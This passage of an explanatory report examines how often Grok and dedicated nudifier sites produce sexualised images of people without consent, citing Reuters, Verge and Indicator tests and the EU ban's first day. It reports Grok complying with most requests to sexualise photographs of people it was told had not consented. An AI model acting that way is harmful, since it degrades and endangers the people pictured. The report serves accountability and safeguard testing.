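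The number of images of people in minimal attire probably fell even more sharply than their share, because X had meanwhile limited @Grok's image tools to paying users. Verified users made 22% of all @Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose @Grok had been making 100 images a minute, 53 of them showing people in minimal attire. If verified users carried on at the same pace and everyone else stopped, it would make 22 images a minute, and about two of those would show people in minimal attire, a fall of about 96%.

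xAI's changes of 8 January are the most likely explanation. The company made them amid a public outcry, and governments and regulators were already asking questions, so outside pressure probably helped. The Joint Statement can't have contributed, because the regulators published it 40 days after AI Forensics' second check.

X reported a smaller fall, of about half, to the OPC in March. The original number is missing, and it is also unclear what X counted as a violation and which periods it compared. If X started looking harder for violations in January, it would have found a larger share of them, and the real fall could be greater than half. If it compared March with a quiet month before the surge, a fall by half would put violations below their level before the surge.

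Outsiders can't easily check such a claim. To study nudification tools, AlgorithmWatch asked several companies for publicly accessible data under the Digital Services Act. Apple and Google provided it, but X refused, arguing that the group had not shown how its research related to the risks the law covers. Oliver Marsh, the group's head of tech research, thinks the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, he quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

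### Tests of Grok after the January changes

AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok outside its public account and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The pictures were far more explicit than those on X. These conversations are unlikely to be typical, since outsiders can normally see only those that users have shared.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the chatbot directly. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

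- Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person.
- On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43, or 67%.

With so few requests, the difference between the two rounds could be due to chance. xAI could argue that its block was not fully in place during the first round, which began on the day the company extended the block to Grok's private versions. It can't argue this about the second round, two weeks later.

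ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. This supports the OPC's view that xAI could have offered a safer image tool, although the test does not show whether the rivals also refuse harmless edits. Nor does it show whether Grok would have produced full nudity or sex acts, because the reporters did not ask for them.

A reporter for The Verge got more explicit results with photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothing for free in its app, on its website and in X's chat window, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. His test used photographs of one man, so it doesn't show how Grok treated pictures of women.

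The later evidence is more limited. On 9 March, two weeks after the Joint Statement, Offlimits got Grok to undress a man in a video, which helped to persuade the Dutch court. According to NewsX, an NBC News review in April found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images that users had posted on X in the previous month. This count is a minimum and cannot be fairly compared with the January figures of thousands an hour, because NBC collected examples while the January studies estimated totals.

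These results are consistent with a sharp fall in public images and with safeguards that still fail some of the time. They do not show how often the safeguards fail now, and in June the OPC still considered the safeguards unproven.

### Nudification sites on the day of the ban

Dedicated nudification sites have received less attention than Grok, but they had a large audience long before the ban. Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (November 2025), a Dutch study, found that a Google search led directly to pages that listed and promoted such sites. It found no apps made specifically for nudification in the Apple and Google stores. If that is still true, the Commission's questions to Google about its search engine may matter more than those about app stores.

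On the morning of 2 December 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million. Visits don't measure how many images were made, since some people leave without uploading anything and others come back many times. The October figures predate the ban, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show whether the ban works.

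NewsIreland.EU reports that only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. Its owner may have closed it because of the ban or for some other reason.

Indicator also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist:

| Result | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|
| Rejected the picture because of its content | 0 |
| Started to undress the person without payment | 8 |
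| Showed a nude result free of charge | 6 |

The results do not prove that any site broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people, and a nude of an invented woman is legal under it. Mantzarlis says only that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent images of people who have not consented. In a press release the same day, the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) made the stronger claim that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards.

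The test is still good evidence that eight of the sites had no reliable way to check consent. A site that had one would have asked for proof before it began, and an invented woman can't give any. The only other explanation is that the sites recognised the picture as synthetic and decided that it needed no consent.

Journalists and politicians have credited this research to different organisations, which makes it sound like several studies. NewsIreland.EU attributes it to Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, and says that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned it. The Austrian Greens credit Agora and Indicator together. Benjamin Shultz, who wrote the Indicator article with Alexios Mantzarlis, also holds a data fellowship with Agora. The matching figures in these accounts are therefore not independent evidence.

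The result also covers only the first day. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her comparison is fair if the same sites are still online in the summer. Their presence on the first morning mainly shows that the owners had not left the EU market voluntarily.

### Why a consent checkbox proves little

The sites seem to have responded to the law mainly by adding a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. But the law requires explicit consent from the woman in the photograph, who never sees this prompt.

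A checkbox can't distinguish users who have the pictured woman's permission from users who are lying, because both can tick it. The liars may well be in the majority, since a man whose girlfriend agrees to a nude picture has little need for software to generate one. The checkbox mainly benefits the site's owner, who can blame the user afterwards, though it may also discourage a few hesitant users and help prosecutors show that a user knew the rules.

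### Why outsiders can't easily test the safeguards

Indicator used an invented person because uploading a stranger's photograph could produce a fake nude of her, the harm that the ban is meant to prevent. Making such an image without consent is now a crime in England and Wales. The site may also keep the photograph.

Researchers can test the tools with photographs of themselves, as the reporters who tested Grok did. But because they have agreed to the resulting picture, the site's operator can say that nobody's rights were at stake. They also have to give photographs of their own faces to a company they have good reason to distrust. Journalists cannot run tests with children's photographs, since a successful test could produce child sexual abuse material.

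Mantzarlis and Shultz think regulators need either full insight into how the sites process uploaded photographs or a "safe-harbor" scheme that would protect testers from legal trouble. Adults would donate real photographs of themselves for the tests. A tester could upload one without proof of consent and record whether the site asks for it. The volunteers would have to accept that a fake nude of them might leak, so a regulator should probably run such tests itself, with powers to make the site delete the results.
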